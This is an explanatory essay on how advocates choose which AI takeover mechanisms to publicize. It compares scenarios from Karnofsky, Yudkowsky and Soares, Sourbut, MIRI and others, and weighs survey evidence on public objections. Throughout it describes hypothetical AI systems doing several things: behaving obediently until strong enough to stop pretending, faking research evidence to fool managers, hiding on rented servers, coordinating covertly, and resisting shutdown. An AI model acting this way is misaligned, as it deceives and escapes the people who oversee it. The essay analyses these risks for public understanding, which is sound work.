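# How advocacy goals shape which AI takeover mechanisms get publicized

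## What a takeover mechanism is and why writers choose among them

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. None has happened, so anyone who warns about one has to describe a hypothetical event. An AI might break into computer networks, release a disease, hire people to act for it, or run so much of the economy that switching it off would do too much damage. Writers often choose among these scenarios with an audience in mind, looking for one that answers a common objection, supports a particular law, or will be taken seriously by government ministers.

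The difficulty became public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. When readers asked how, Coxon replied that he needed to work on explaining it and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Associated Press reporters in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

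### Mechanism, scenario and threat model

The definition of takeover above comes from *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021), which compares seven accounts then circulating among AI safety researchers. The definition does not require violence or extinction. In one of the seven accounts, Clarke and Martin guess there is about an even chance that the AI systems leave some humans alone, though those humans would have little say over their future.

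Official documents tend to use a related term, loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) follows the report's 2025 edition in distinguishing passive from active loss of control. It is passive when people delegate important decisions to AI because competitors do so or because they trust its judgement, and active when AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. Many writers call it gradual disempowerment when control is lost through growing dependence, without a sudden seizure of power.

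A takeover mechanism is the concrete means by which AI systems gain control in a given account. A scenario is a step-by-step story of how a takeover could happen, and it may combine several mechanisms. A threat model is a more general account of what goes wrong, why, and with what result. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has all three. Its first part presents a threat model, arguing that developers will build AI with goals nobody intended and the power to pursue them. Its second part presents a scenario in which an invented AI called Sable escapes from an invented company. One mechanism in that scenario is a pandemic that sweeps the world.

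The philosopher Adam Bales defines a threat model as "a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe". According to the LessWrong forum's entry on *Threat models*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wants one to have two parts: a development model of how people build artificial general intelligence, and a risk model of how it then leads to an existential catastrophe. Neither definition requires the catastrophe to be likely. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Bales writes that he does not aim to outline the most probable future, and he compares his work to that of NASA engineers considering how a mission might fail. The engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention, but do not have to show that any will occur.

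### Three variables that tell the scenarios apart

Clarke and Martin use three variables to distinguish their seven scenarios. One is speed, meaning whether AI capabilities jump over a very short period, much faster than past progress would suggest. At the sudden extreme, the world is otherwise much like today's when a single system rapidly becomes a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. At the gradual extreme, companies and governments hand policing, logistics and management to steadily better systems over many years, and the loss of control can't be dated to a particular day.

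Takeover mechanisms also differ in whether one AI takes control or many do. In a story by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, one system buys more computing hardware than its rivals, uses it to improve itself, and pulls ahead until it can defeat all opposition. In a story by the researcher Andrew Critch, several systems reach superintelligence within months of one another, agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors, and each run a large share of some industry.

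The last variable is the AI systems' goals. All seven scenarios involve misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers and users did not intend, but the misalignment can arise in different ways. In outer misalignment, the developers reward the wrong thing. For example, a police system trained to lower reported crime may learn to suppress the reports. In inner misalignment, the system picks up an unrelated aim in training, such as avoiding shutdown, and may behave obediently until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Outer misalignment also varies in degree. In Clarke and Martin's analysis, the further the training objective is from what people want, the earlier the point of no return arrives and the more small disasters people are likely to see beforehand.

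These variables limit which means of takeover will sound believable, but they leave the author largely free to choose. A story in which a single AI with an accidental goal takes over suddenly can end with a pathogen or a swarm of drones. If capabilities jump overnight, the AI starts with almost nothing, so the author has to give it some extraordinary technique for gaining power. If capabilities rise slowly, people will already have given AI systems factories, bank accounts and perhaps weapons, so the technique can be modest, but the author must explain why people kept deploying the systems through years of warning signs.

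### The recurring mechanisms

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, lists seven techniques an AI could use to gain power and says they could all interact. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes many of the same techniques in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Six mechanisms recur in these and other public accounts.

- Hacking. An AI that can break into most computer systems could steal money, run copies of itself on other people's servers and disable equipment that its opponents rely on. 80,000 Hours points to Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010 although they had no internet connection.
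- Persuading or paying people. An AI without a body could get humans to do its physical work through wages, promises, deception or blackmail. In Karnofsky's version, human allies rent property and servers in their own names, which makes it hard for the authorities to notice whose headquarters they are.
- Engineered pathogens. By releasing a new disease, or threatening to, an AI could kill or cow the people able to resist it. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, notes in Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026) that a bioweapon features in one outcome of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the non-profit AI Futures Project.
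- Molecular nanotechnology. These are proposed machines that build things, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. An AI that had them could make its own factories and weapons and would no longer need human labour. Yudkowsky and Soares put tiny molecular machines in the chapter that ends the Sable story and, in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, call that ending their best guess at what physics allows.
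- Drones and robots. These would give an AI physical force, whether it hijacked machines already in service or arranged for new ones to leave the factory with a back door.
- Economic dependence. People put AI in charge of production, finance and administration until switching it off would mean ruin. The AI need not attack anyone.

News reports often list misuse alongside takeover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe, humans weaponizing powerful AI and humans losing control of it, and includes biological weapons in both. The Associated Press report that quoted Coxon also described a scenario from the research organization RAND in which people use AI to help them plan and carry out a bioweapon attack, which would be a catastrophe but not a takeover. A writer who mentions only a pathogen therefore leaves it unclear whether the threat is terrorists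 using AI or AI itself.

### What governs the choice

Karnofsky says he is writing for the many people who can imagine humans misusing AI but find the idea of AI itself going to war with humanity comical. They ask how software could be dangerous without a body, or why nobody would pull the plug. So he sets superintelligence aside and asks them to imagine a huge number of AI systems about as capable as people. Their objection strongly influences which mechanism he describes. Readers who expect someone to unplug the machine need to hear about AI running on secretly rented servers, and a passage on molecular machines would give them another claim to doubt.

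A writer may also want to support a policy. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways the arrival of advanced AI could go badly, warns that a measure which helps in one scenario can make another worse. Its main example is the choice between controlling AI and distributing it. Some dangers are reasons to restrict the strongest models to governments or trusted parties, but that remedy would look perverse to anyone who mainly fears the concentration of power. Anyone who already favours one of these policies has a motive to tell a story that supports it. Planners can guard against this by choosing several deliberately different futures, as the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, does in *Advanced AI possible futures*, which builds five scenarios from two variables.

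Writers may also choose a mechanism because they want to sound neither alarmist nor complacent. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, advises advocates to concentrate on nearer dangers, such as poorly controlled AI in military settings, partly because these will be "an easier sell" to officials who would dismiss a dramatic takeover. Steckler thinks a military takeover is unlikely, so this advice fits his own beliefs. An advocate who expects a takeover would have to give up a warning that might motivate some people more. Karnofsky, for example, writes that he would probably still be working on poverty in low-income countries if unemployment and misinformation were the biggest concerns about AI, so a milder warning might not have moved him.

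Two other pressures have less to do with persuasion. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the Sable story "because it's plausible and easy to write." They set it close to the present because a later date would have required more invented technology, and each invention would have distracted the reader. *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* explains that they also slowed the story down. They consider it entirely plausible that Sable could have leapt straight to superintelligence, but thought so quick a plot would have felt less plausible. They call the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic" than an accurate one would be. The story changed again when the video channel AI in Context retold it. According to the channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the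 makers had 40 minutes, cut several plot points for simplicity, and made other changes to bring Sable closer to current AI systems.

The other pressure is reluctance to publish dangerous detail. Writers in the field use the term "information hazard" for true information that does harm when it spreads. A vivid account of an engineered pathogen might give a malicious reader an idea for an attack, or the details needed to carry it out. Omitting those details is safer, but it can make the deadliest mechanisms look the vaguest. One of the stories from 80,000 Hours ends with everyone in the world dying at once, perhaps from a biological or chemical weapon that the AI made in secret, and gives no particulars. A reader cannot tell whether the details were left out as a precaution or never worked out.

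### Selection is not falsehood

Persuasive selection means choosing which true or plausible account to publicize based on its effect on an audience. It does not require lying. Bales, for instance, tells readers that he will discuss how AI could assist cyberattacks but not the possibility that it strengthens defence more than attack, because his subject is how things might go wrong. Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, likewise presents his short story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* as a sample from the most devastating futures he finds plausible, not as a prediction.

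A collection of plausible accounts can still mislead. Suppose that ten routes to takeover are equally plausible and that eight of them are slow. If every author picks one of the two sudden routes because an attack makes a better plot, a reader could find every story plausible and still wrongly conclude that takeovers are sudden. News coverage may already be skewed in a similar way. Five of Clarke and Martin's seven scenarios involve no sudden jump in capabilities, and several depend on people's growing reliance on AI. The Axios list includes weapons, attacks on infrastructure, the centralization of power and runaway self-improvement, but not gradual economic dependence. However, one article is weak evidence, and Clarke and Martin chose prominent scenarios rather than a representative sample.

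Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Resources for Part II* that Sable's story "isn't a prediction". They say that any single route is improbable once it is described in enough detail, and that the outcome is easier to foresee than the route because many routes lead to it. If so, choosing one route for its clarity doesn't weaken the conclusion. But this reply depends on the claim that many routes lead to the same outcome, and they have to argue for it in the book because a single story can't show it. Even a reader who accepts the claim may want to know which route is most likely before deciding what to regulate.

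Advocates use this freedom in different ways. Some stick to ordinary means, such as hacking and hired help, to answer readers who think people could just unplug the machine. Others describe the mechanism they actually believe in, however strange. Still others say little about the mechanism, or start from familiar harms and real incidents. Critics object that takeover stories of any kind serve the companies that sell AI. These advocates and critics disagree about four questions: which accounts persuade people, whether the mechanism changes the policy conclusion, whether published scenarios match what researchers think is likely, and what readers can infer from a story chosen to persuade them.

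## Using ordinary means to answer "just unplug it"

Writers who want to answer "just unplug it" often limit themselves to means that everyone agrees exist, such as rented servers, bank transfers, stolen passwords and hired staff. If AI systems could take over with those alone, sceptics could not reject the argument for relying on exotic technology, and any more powerful technology would only increase the danger.

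Ricón (2022), in *Set Sail For Fail?*, defends this approach as a general rule that an argument should use the fewest premises needed to establish its conclusion. He supposes that the technological pessimists are right, and that an AI can't build nanotechnology beyond what living cells already do, improve itself much, or manipulate people better than a skilled con artist. He still finds it dangerous if it thinks fast, remembers everything and plans well. Ricón doesn't rule out the exotic technologies, but he points out that checking them is a lot of work. If people must either go on thinking AI risk is fake or read *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler's technical book on molecular machines, he expects most to skip the book. He thinks a plainer case would reach a broader audience, but he offers no test of this.

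### Hundreds of millions of ordinary workers

Karnofsky develops this approach at length in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, and he concedes a lot to the sceptic. He assumes that each AI system is human-level and can do only what a person working remotely from a computer could do. He sets aside the question of motive by asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and then to work out what would happen. By "defeat" he means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so subtle manipulation doesn't count.

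Such ordinary workers are dangerous because there could be so many of them. Training a large AI model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains one also has the hardware to run many copies. Karnofsky takes his estimates from "biological anchors", a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI would need, and he supposes that such AI arrives around 2036. Researchers count computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. He assumes 10^30 FLOP to train the model and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy:

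10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time.

The developer could therefore use the same amount of computing as training took to run about 300 million copies for a year each. If training took a year, the same machines could run all the copies at once. They would number over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to use it more efficiently, which might increase their number into the billions.

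These inputs are rough. The running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and the training figure is ten times the computing power she expects to be available in 2036. Karnofsky says her central assumptions, in which human-level AI arrives later, would give an even larger population.

Ricón disputes the count because it ignores memory. He supposes that OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 1,024 graphics chips. Going by processing speed alone, those chips could run roughly 100,000 copies, each producing about a word a second. But one copy needs 350 gigabytes of memory and each chip has 32, so only about 90 copies would fit. That figure is too low, because a server can load a model once and use it for many tasks in parallel, with extra memory only for each task's text. The true number would lie somewhere between the two. Ricón still accepts Karnofsky's conclusion. He thinks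 that one fast system with a good plan would be enough, and that a system that could break into data centres would have far more hardware than its developer used to train it.

### A base that nobody can switch off

The copies would still run on servers that people could unplug, and Karnofsky admits that this would make things harder for them. In his main version, they wait while companies put AI systems to work throughout the economy because it is profitable. The systems mostly behave themselves, much as a population on the brink of revolt avoids isolated attacks that are bound to fail, and they look for an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run servers and factories without interference.

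Human allies could rent a base for the AI copies. The copies might also find security holes in their own company's servers and fake evidence of research, so that managers don't notice they are doing something else. If AI systems already operate military drones, they could defend territory or offer a government a deal. Once the base exists, the copies earn the money to expand it. Karnofsky expects people to hesitate before attacking it, as they hesitate before attacking a small but well-armed country, and thinks the scale of the threat could stay unclear until late.

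Karnofsky thinks it would in many ways be more dangerous if humanity were careful and ran only a few human-level systems, as a sceptic might expect, because any AI that got loose would then have large amounts of computing power available to it. He describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped system could copy itself onto a few hacked servers, recruit helpers and rent more machines, and the operation would look to an outsider like people running a trading business.

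The argument depends less on the numbers than on the premise that the AI systems side with one another. If they don't, the systems that people still control could help find and stop the hostile ones. Karnofsky replies to this "balance of power" objection by saying that such a balance doesn't help if the AI systems share goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate, which he asked the reader to suppose at the start. In a footnote on how they might coordinate, he suggests that they could open email accounts. This would let them communicate, but it doesn't explain why systems built by rival companies would agree.

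### Who would pull the plug

In *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023), AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut describes a visit to the UK Foreign Office, where one of the officials' main questions was whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Researchers in his field tend to answer that an AI will often have an incentive to prevent its operator from shutting it down, because doing so helps it do its task better. Sourbut was glad that the conversation focused instead on mechanics, meaning the properties that make any system hard to switch off, whatever its goals. He lists six of these properties and illustrates them mostly with things that officials already worry about.

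- Rapidity. The system becomes powerful faster than people can react, like a flash flood.
- Imperceptibility. Nobody notices its power or its harmful purpose in time, as in a coup.
- Robustness. It has no single point of failure. Engineers already build online services to keep running when someone cuts the power to one machine.
- Dependence. Switching it off would hurt the people who rely on it, as the collapse of a large bank would.
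- Defence. It can fight back with weapons, hacking, publicity or legal protection.
- Expansionism. It copies itself or grows, like an invasive species.

A system with enough of any one of these could be very hard to shut down. Sourbut says he doesn't know how to mitigate some of them, including robustness, since customers want reliable software. In discussing dependence, he also asks who the "we" in the officials' question would be. People whose livelihoods rely on a system have a reason to oppose its removal, and agreement is harder to get when the danger is less certain.

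Sourbut found the discussion productive and says the officials filled in some of the gaps themselves. This is one visitor's impression of one conversation, so it can't show that arguments about mechanics persuade officials better than arguments about incentives. But others have since treated shutdown as a hard practical problem. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), a news feature about a RAND analysis, opens with the same question. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three ways to stop an AI that has already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools used against it. There would be no reason to study such extreme measures if the AI could simply be unplugged. However, Vermeer assumes that the AI has already spread, so the paper doesn't show whether one could.

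Officials would also need to know what they were fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US national security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One key need that emerged was establishing who or what was behind the attack, because other countries' responses would depend on it.

### Handing over control

A different objection is that people would never put AI in charge of anything important, or would take back control in time. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay by a single author at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, answers that AI would not need to seize power because people will willingly give it control when doing so works. In 2016, Google used AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy it used to cool servers by 40%, and the essay argues that such a gain soon becomes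 the baseline.

Competition then puts cautious firms at a disadvantage. Suppose two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to study each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade hundreds or thousands of times more each day. Removing AI also gets harder. If a hospital uses AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100, anyone who proposes removing it is proposing to let 100 more people die each week.

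The essay's main example of a failed shutdown comes from 1931, when Thomas Edison died and the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights instead. The essay therefore calls "we can just shut it down" a "fabricated option", meaning that it is physically possible but nobody should expect it to happen.

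This evidence is mostly analogy. The author concedes that people will accept more disruption to escape a real threat than to honour an inventor. In 2020 many governments closed schools and businesses for weeks although the public disagreed about how dangerous the coronavirus was. But they acted country by country, after the virus had spread, and a similar delay could be fatal with a system that copies itself. The essay also grants less than Karnofsky does, because it assumes that the systems eventually become superintelligent and only the way they gain access to power is ordinary.

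Other writers keep a superhuman AI but give it only familiar weapons: drones, malware and diseases. They do this to answer people who trust governments and armies to notice the danger and stop it. In one such story, an AI that advises a technology company secretly installs copies of itself in rival companies' systems, then helps every major power to automate its factories and its forces. Automating the economy is harder for the AI than killing people, but it has to come first, because otherwise nobody would be left to maintain the AI's machines. Meanwhile officials see false readings on their screens, as Iranian technicians did while Stuxnet was wrecking their centrifuges.

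### The practical obstacles

Critics object that even ordinary means take a long time. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and an AI developing new weapons would also need factories, materials and tests. More thinking may not speed this up much. Researchers publish over a hundred times as many papers a year as they did seventy years ago, without any obvious matching rise in the pace of discovery. A person hired as the AI's front man could also betray it, and governments could freeze its bank accounts or blockade any territory it held.

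The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone brings progress "thinkism". Ricón considers Kelly's objection a good argument and agrees that the need for real-world experiments would hold an AI back, but he replies that the AI could carry them out. It could raise money through ransomware or cryptocurrency, invent a human persona, lease a laboratory and hire staff, and perhaps keep all this secret until it was too late. Defenders of faster scenarios add that a better engineer needs fewer trials, and that an AI with several technologies to choose from needs only one where careful thought can replace most of the testing. History also has many examples of people who ruled through a front man.

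These obstacles most weaken stories in which an AI starts with nothing and wins within months. They also show a drawback of granting the sceptic that the AI is no cleverer than people. Such an AI has to solve engineering problems much as people do, and a hundred million extra researchers can't make a cell culture grow faster. A slower takeover avoids this difficulty but has to stay hidden for years, perhaps while the authorities have capable AI of their own. Karnofsky guesses that there would be some warning signs, but he notes that civil wars and revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly. The handover MIRI describes is the least exposed to this criticism, because humans build the factories themselves and connect the AI to them.

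### Whether the public holds this objection

All these writers are answering people who doubt that AI could defeat or escape human control. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023), the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults about a statement by the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. It then sorted the written explanations of the 342 people who disagreed by theme, and one explanation could contain several themes.

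| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

Only two people mentioned the lack of a body, an objection that Karnofsky takes care to answer. Among those who expected humans to stay in control, one didn't see why someone couldn't just shut off the computer, but more said that AI only does what people program it to do. A story about rented servers is little use in answering someone who accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks climate change is more urgent.

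The survey probably understates how many people think AI could simply be turned off. The statement named other threats, which invited people to compare them. The coders also counted only what respondents wrote, and someone who wrote that AI won't cause extinction may have assumed that somebody would turn it off. Rethink Priorities also warns that the reasons people give may be rationalizations. The sample was not weighted to represent the country, and some replies are now dated, such as one from a person who felt reassured because Siri couldn't take dictation reliably.

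More recently, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning. The survey's nine statements came from the main objections raised in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Thirty-five percent of respondents agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 42% thought that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. The off switch is therefore a common argument among the people AI safety writers often meet, which may be why those writers answer it so often.

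It is less clear that answering this objection changes minds. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, only 15% believed an AI could simply be switched off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to study such terms. Field also gave each participant one of four short readings, including a vivid scenario set in the near future and an ordinary news article for comparison. Opinions barely changed after any of them. Only 87 people got past that stage, too few to detect a small effect, and Field did not test Karnofsky's essay or Sourbut's list. Nobody has shown that describing a takeover by ordinary means persuades sceptics better than describing an exotic one.

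Objections made in public debate support the same conclusion. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. Two arguments stood out among guests who were optimistic about existential risk. Ten speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Others argued that AI, being designed rather than evolved, would lack the drives that might lead it to harm people. Karnofsky can answer the first argument, since his AI doesn't need to be superintelligent, but he doesn't answer the second in this essay because he leaves motives for later.

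### What the ordinary story leaves out

Nearly all these accounts leave out the AI's motives. Ricón gives his AI the goal of making Earth uninhabitable, and *Takeover Not Required* puts how AI acquires bad goals outside its scope. A reader may finish convinced that AI could win a war against humanity and still see no reason to expect one. Ricón himself believes that an AI could take over by ordinary means, yet he judged in 2022 that the existing kinds of model were most likely safe to scale up. Karnofsky thinks AI's ability to win should be worrying enough by itself. If people are about to build something that could end civilization, he says, they should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous.

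The means that readers remember best may also not be the ones a writer expects to matter first. Sourbut predicts that dependence will be the first thing to make AI hard to unplug, and that emotional attachment may contribute as much as economic need. He worries that people will come to see AI systems as friends or partners and object, for the systems' sake, to switching them off. Officials who remember only the weapons and self-copying software from his list would be watching for threats he expects later. Karnofsky's account includes growing economic dependence, but mainly as background to a military defeat.

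Limiting the AI to human abilities leaves out still more. Karnofsky briefly summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could invent overwhelming weapons and outplan any human opponent, then sets it aside as unnecessary without calling it wrong. Ricón acknowledges that he describes only part of the total risk, and that a fuller case would add the dangers of technologies he has excluded. A reader who prepares only for the AI in the plain story, which rents servers and hires staff, would be underprepared for the one that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, which could build molecular machines.

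## Describing the mechanism the writer believes in

Some writers think it is a mistake to leave out dangers that sound strange. If they expect AI to build molecular machines but write only about rented servers, readers get a false idea of what they believe. Many who argue this way have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), alongside Yudkowsky and Soares. They advise stating the odd belief, admitting that it sounds odd, and explaining the reasons for it. They also think the general argument about smarter-than-human AI is enough to support the warning, even if a reader doubts any particular story.

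### The argument against trimming

Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in a LessWrong discussion that artificial general intelligence is important largely because it is a technology that produces other technologies. He concluded that people who won't discuss anything that sounds like science fiction can't discuss it properly.

Some advocates prefer to start with ordinary dangers and bring in the strange ones once the listener is committed. Bensinger called this manipulative and doubted it could work, because essays and papers circulate freely and nobody controls which one a newcomer reads first. He was also skeptical of making the whole field sound respectable now and changing its message later. He asked what would trigger the change, and why people recruited with milder arguments would go along with it.

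Bensinger also thought trimming attracts the wrong people. Many of the central arguments can't be made to sound ordinary, so a writer who wants to sound normal has to drop them or use weaker ones. That may win over readers who dislike science fiction, but it loses sharp readers who notice the weakness and would have been interested in the real argument. He had no figures for either group.

A commenter replied that nobody was asking him to be dishonest. The commenter was not convinced that nanotechnology would work and saw no reason to mention it where the argument didn't need it. A writer could show that plainer routes to takeover are enough, then add that something much smarter than people would probably do stranger things. Bensinger partly agreed. He said that a writer talking to a programmer who is wary of science fiction can focus on something else but should at least mention nanotechnology.

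In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares also argues for being blunt with officials. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief, and that a mild proposal from someone who fears extinction seems fishy. His example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that politicians had never understood its purpose. They had attacked it as a burden on an ordinary industry. He admits that he and the drafter both read the evidence to fit what they already thought.

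His better evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective, since most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. The endorsements concern the book's warning as a whole, so they can't show whether discussing molecular machines helped or hurt. A writer could follow all of his advice and warn that AI may kill everyone, yet never mention nanotechnology.

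### Is nanotechnology the best foot forward?

Writers have argued about this example for over a decade. In 2013 a LessWrong user called leplen, who was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science, asked in *For FAI* whether molecular nanotechnology was "putting our best foot forward". FAI stands for "friendly AI", an older term for AI that is safe and beneficial. leplen was already convinced that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth by manipulating people, rigging elections and outplanning its opponents.

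Arranging atoms at will seemed much more doubtful to leplen. Each atom must overcome large energy barriers, and the equations become far harder to solve as the number of particles grows. leplen compared the task to building a particular Lego structure by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. Adding this technology to a story about AI made it less likely to be true. It also made leplen nervous about showing the story to colleagues, who were the kind of people the field wanted to attract.

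Yudkowsky answered that people had already been through all of this physics, and pointed to Drexler's *Nanosystems*. leplen replied that even if Yudkowsky considered the point settled, his audience did not. This worried Yudkowsky because, as he saw it, leplen had called the idea unsupported and then, when shown the support, switched to calling it bad publicity without retracting the first objection. leplen did not accept that Drexler's work amounted to massive support and said that publicity had been the subject all along.

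Another participant asked what writers would lose by taking leplen's advice if nanotechnology turned out to be possible. They lose nothing if the same precautions work either way, but if molecular machines call for different precautions, the campaign may have recruited many people who will oppose them. Someone who had tried to make a career in the field thought that Drexler was right about the physics, but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build such machines went well beyond Drexler's.

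Yudkowsky kept the nanotechnology example in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster. He says he uses it because others have analysed in detail what nanotechnology could achieve at a minimum. In his scenario, an AI with internet access orders proteins from commercial firms and gets an unwitting person to mix them. The mixture produces a tiny factory, which leads to machines he calls "diamondoid bacteria". These run on sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls this scenario a lower bound: he can't know what a far more capable mind would do, but he thinks it would have this option or a better one.

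This kind of lower bound holds only if the option is possible. A chess beginner can safely say that a grandmaster will find a move at least as good as the beginner's best, provided the beginner's move is legal. If nobody could ever build diamondoid bacteria, the scenario sets no lower bound, and the argument needs another example. Yudkowsky notes that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that they ask this less since the AI system AlphaFold 2. That answers an objection to one step, but the later steps, in which proteins build something much stronger than themselves, are still hypothetical.

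Some writers would replace the machines with an engineered pandemic, which sounds less exotic. Yudkowsky objects that this would break his argument. A pandemic would kill the people who keep the AI's computers running, so the AI would first need its own means of manufacture, which self-copying machines provide. He also worries that readers would start planning how to beat the disease. One person tried a compromise in which the AI keeps a small workforce alive with medicine that delays the illness without curing it. The listeners, fewer than ten people, seemed to find this less like science fiction.

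### The "diamondoid bacteria" critique

In 2023 a computational physicist found that Yudkowsky had apparently coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" two years earlier. The phrase did not appear in the scientific literature, so a reader who searched for it there might conclude that he had invented the science too.

It was based on real research, called diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which aimed to build carbon structures by placing atoms with a microscopic tip but had not got far. In one simulation, the better of two tips failed to leave its pair of carbon atoms on the surface four times out of five, although a later simulation by the researchers did much better. The only experimental team switched from diamond to silicon after ten months, with only a few poor images of the diamond surface. The physicist guessed that at the current rate such factories were at least sixty years away, if they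 were possible at all.

Defenders of the example replied that the rate of human research is the wrong measure, because a million superintelligences might do far more in a few years than human chemists have ever done. One of them guessed a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance that it would be made of diamondoid. The physicist answered that the AI would still have to work through human laboratories at human speed, or spend years building automated ones.

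The critique also reported that Émile Torres, a prominent opponent of the effective altruism movement, had cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss AI risk. leplen had feared this, but it is only one case, and a hostile critic might have found another reason. Few of the sceptics in Rethink Priorities' survey attributed fear of AI to science fiction, but the statement they were responding to didn't mention nanotechnology.

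Yudkowsky later changed his wording. He said he mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to assemble a diamond lattice. The physicist thought the new phrase was worse, because covalent bonds are the ordinary bonds of organic chemistry. Every living bacterium contains them, so the phrase doesn't distinguish the proposed bacteria from living ones.

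Yudkowsky and Soares now start with biology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on their book's website, they point out that algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Inside them, ribosomes assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. Weak forces hold most proteins in shape, which makes them easier for evolution to alter through small mutations. An engineer could plan further ahead and use stronger bonds, such as those in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat living cells as a lower limit on what is possible.

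This version is easier to accept because algae already exist. But cells can also suggest limits. In the 2013 discussion, a biologist pointed out that they make errors at every step, use a great deal of energy to maintain themselves, and build everything from a few dozen standard parts. Another participant replied that jets outperform birds, even though birds also evolved. Algae show that tiny self-copying factories can exist, but not that one could build almost anything its owner asked for, which is what made molecular nanotechnology seem so powerful.

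### Whether to tell a story at all

Some advocates would rather not offer a specific mechanism, because any mechanism gives sceptics details to attack. In an online discussion of a public debate about AI and extinction, one participant defended this approach. Another, a sceptic, asked what the alternative was, since it is very unconvincing to tell people that the AI will find a way because it's really smart. The first suggested describing the general situation, in which companies are on course to build something like a new intelligent species, in billions or trillions of copies and eventually with robot bodies, and nobody has a great plan for finding out whether it means well. The sceptic thought this was the most convincing version of the argument, but as a case for catastrophe rather than extinction.

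Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* also argues without a story, giving ten general points. The first is that AI able to do science is likely to far outperform human intelligence almost as soon as it exists. A reader can accept this and still be unable to picture what happens next. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls someone at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute answering "whirling knives" when he asked how to imagine AI killing people.

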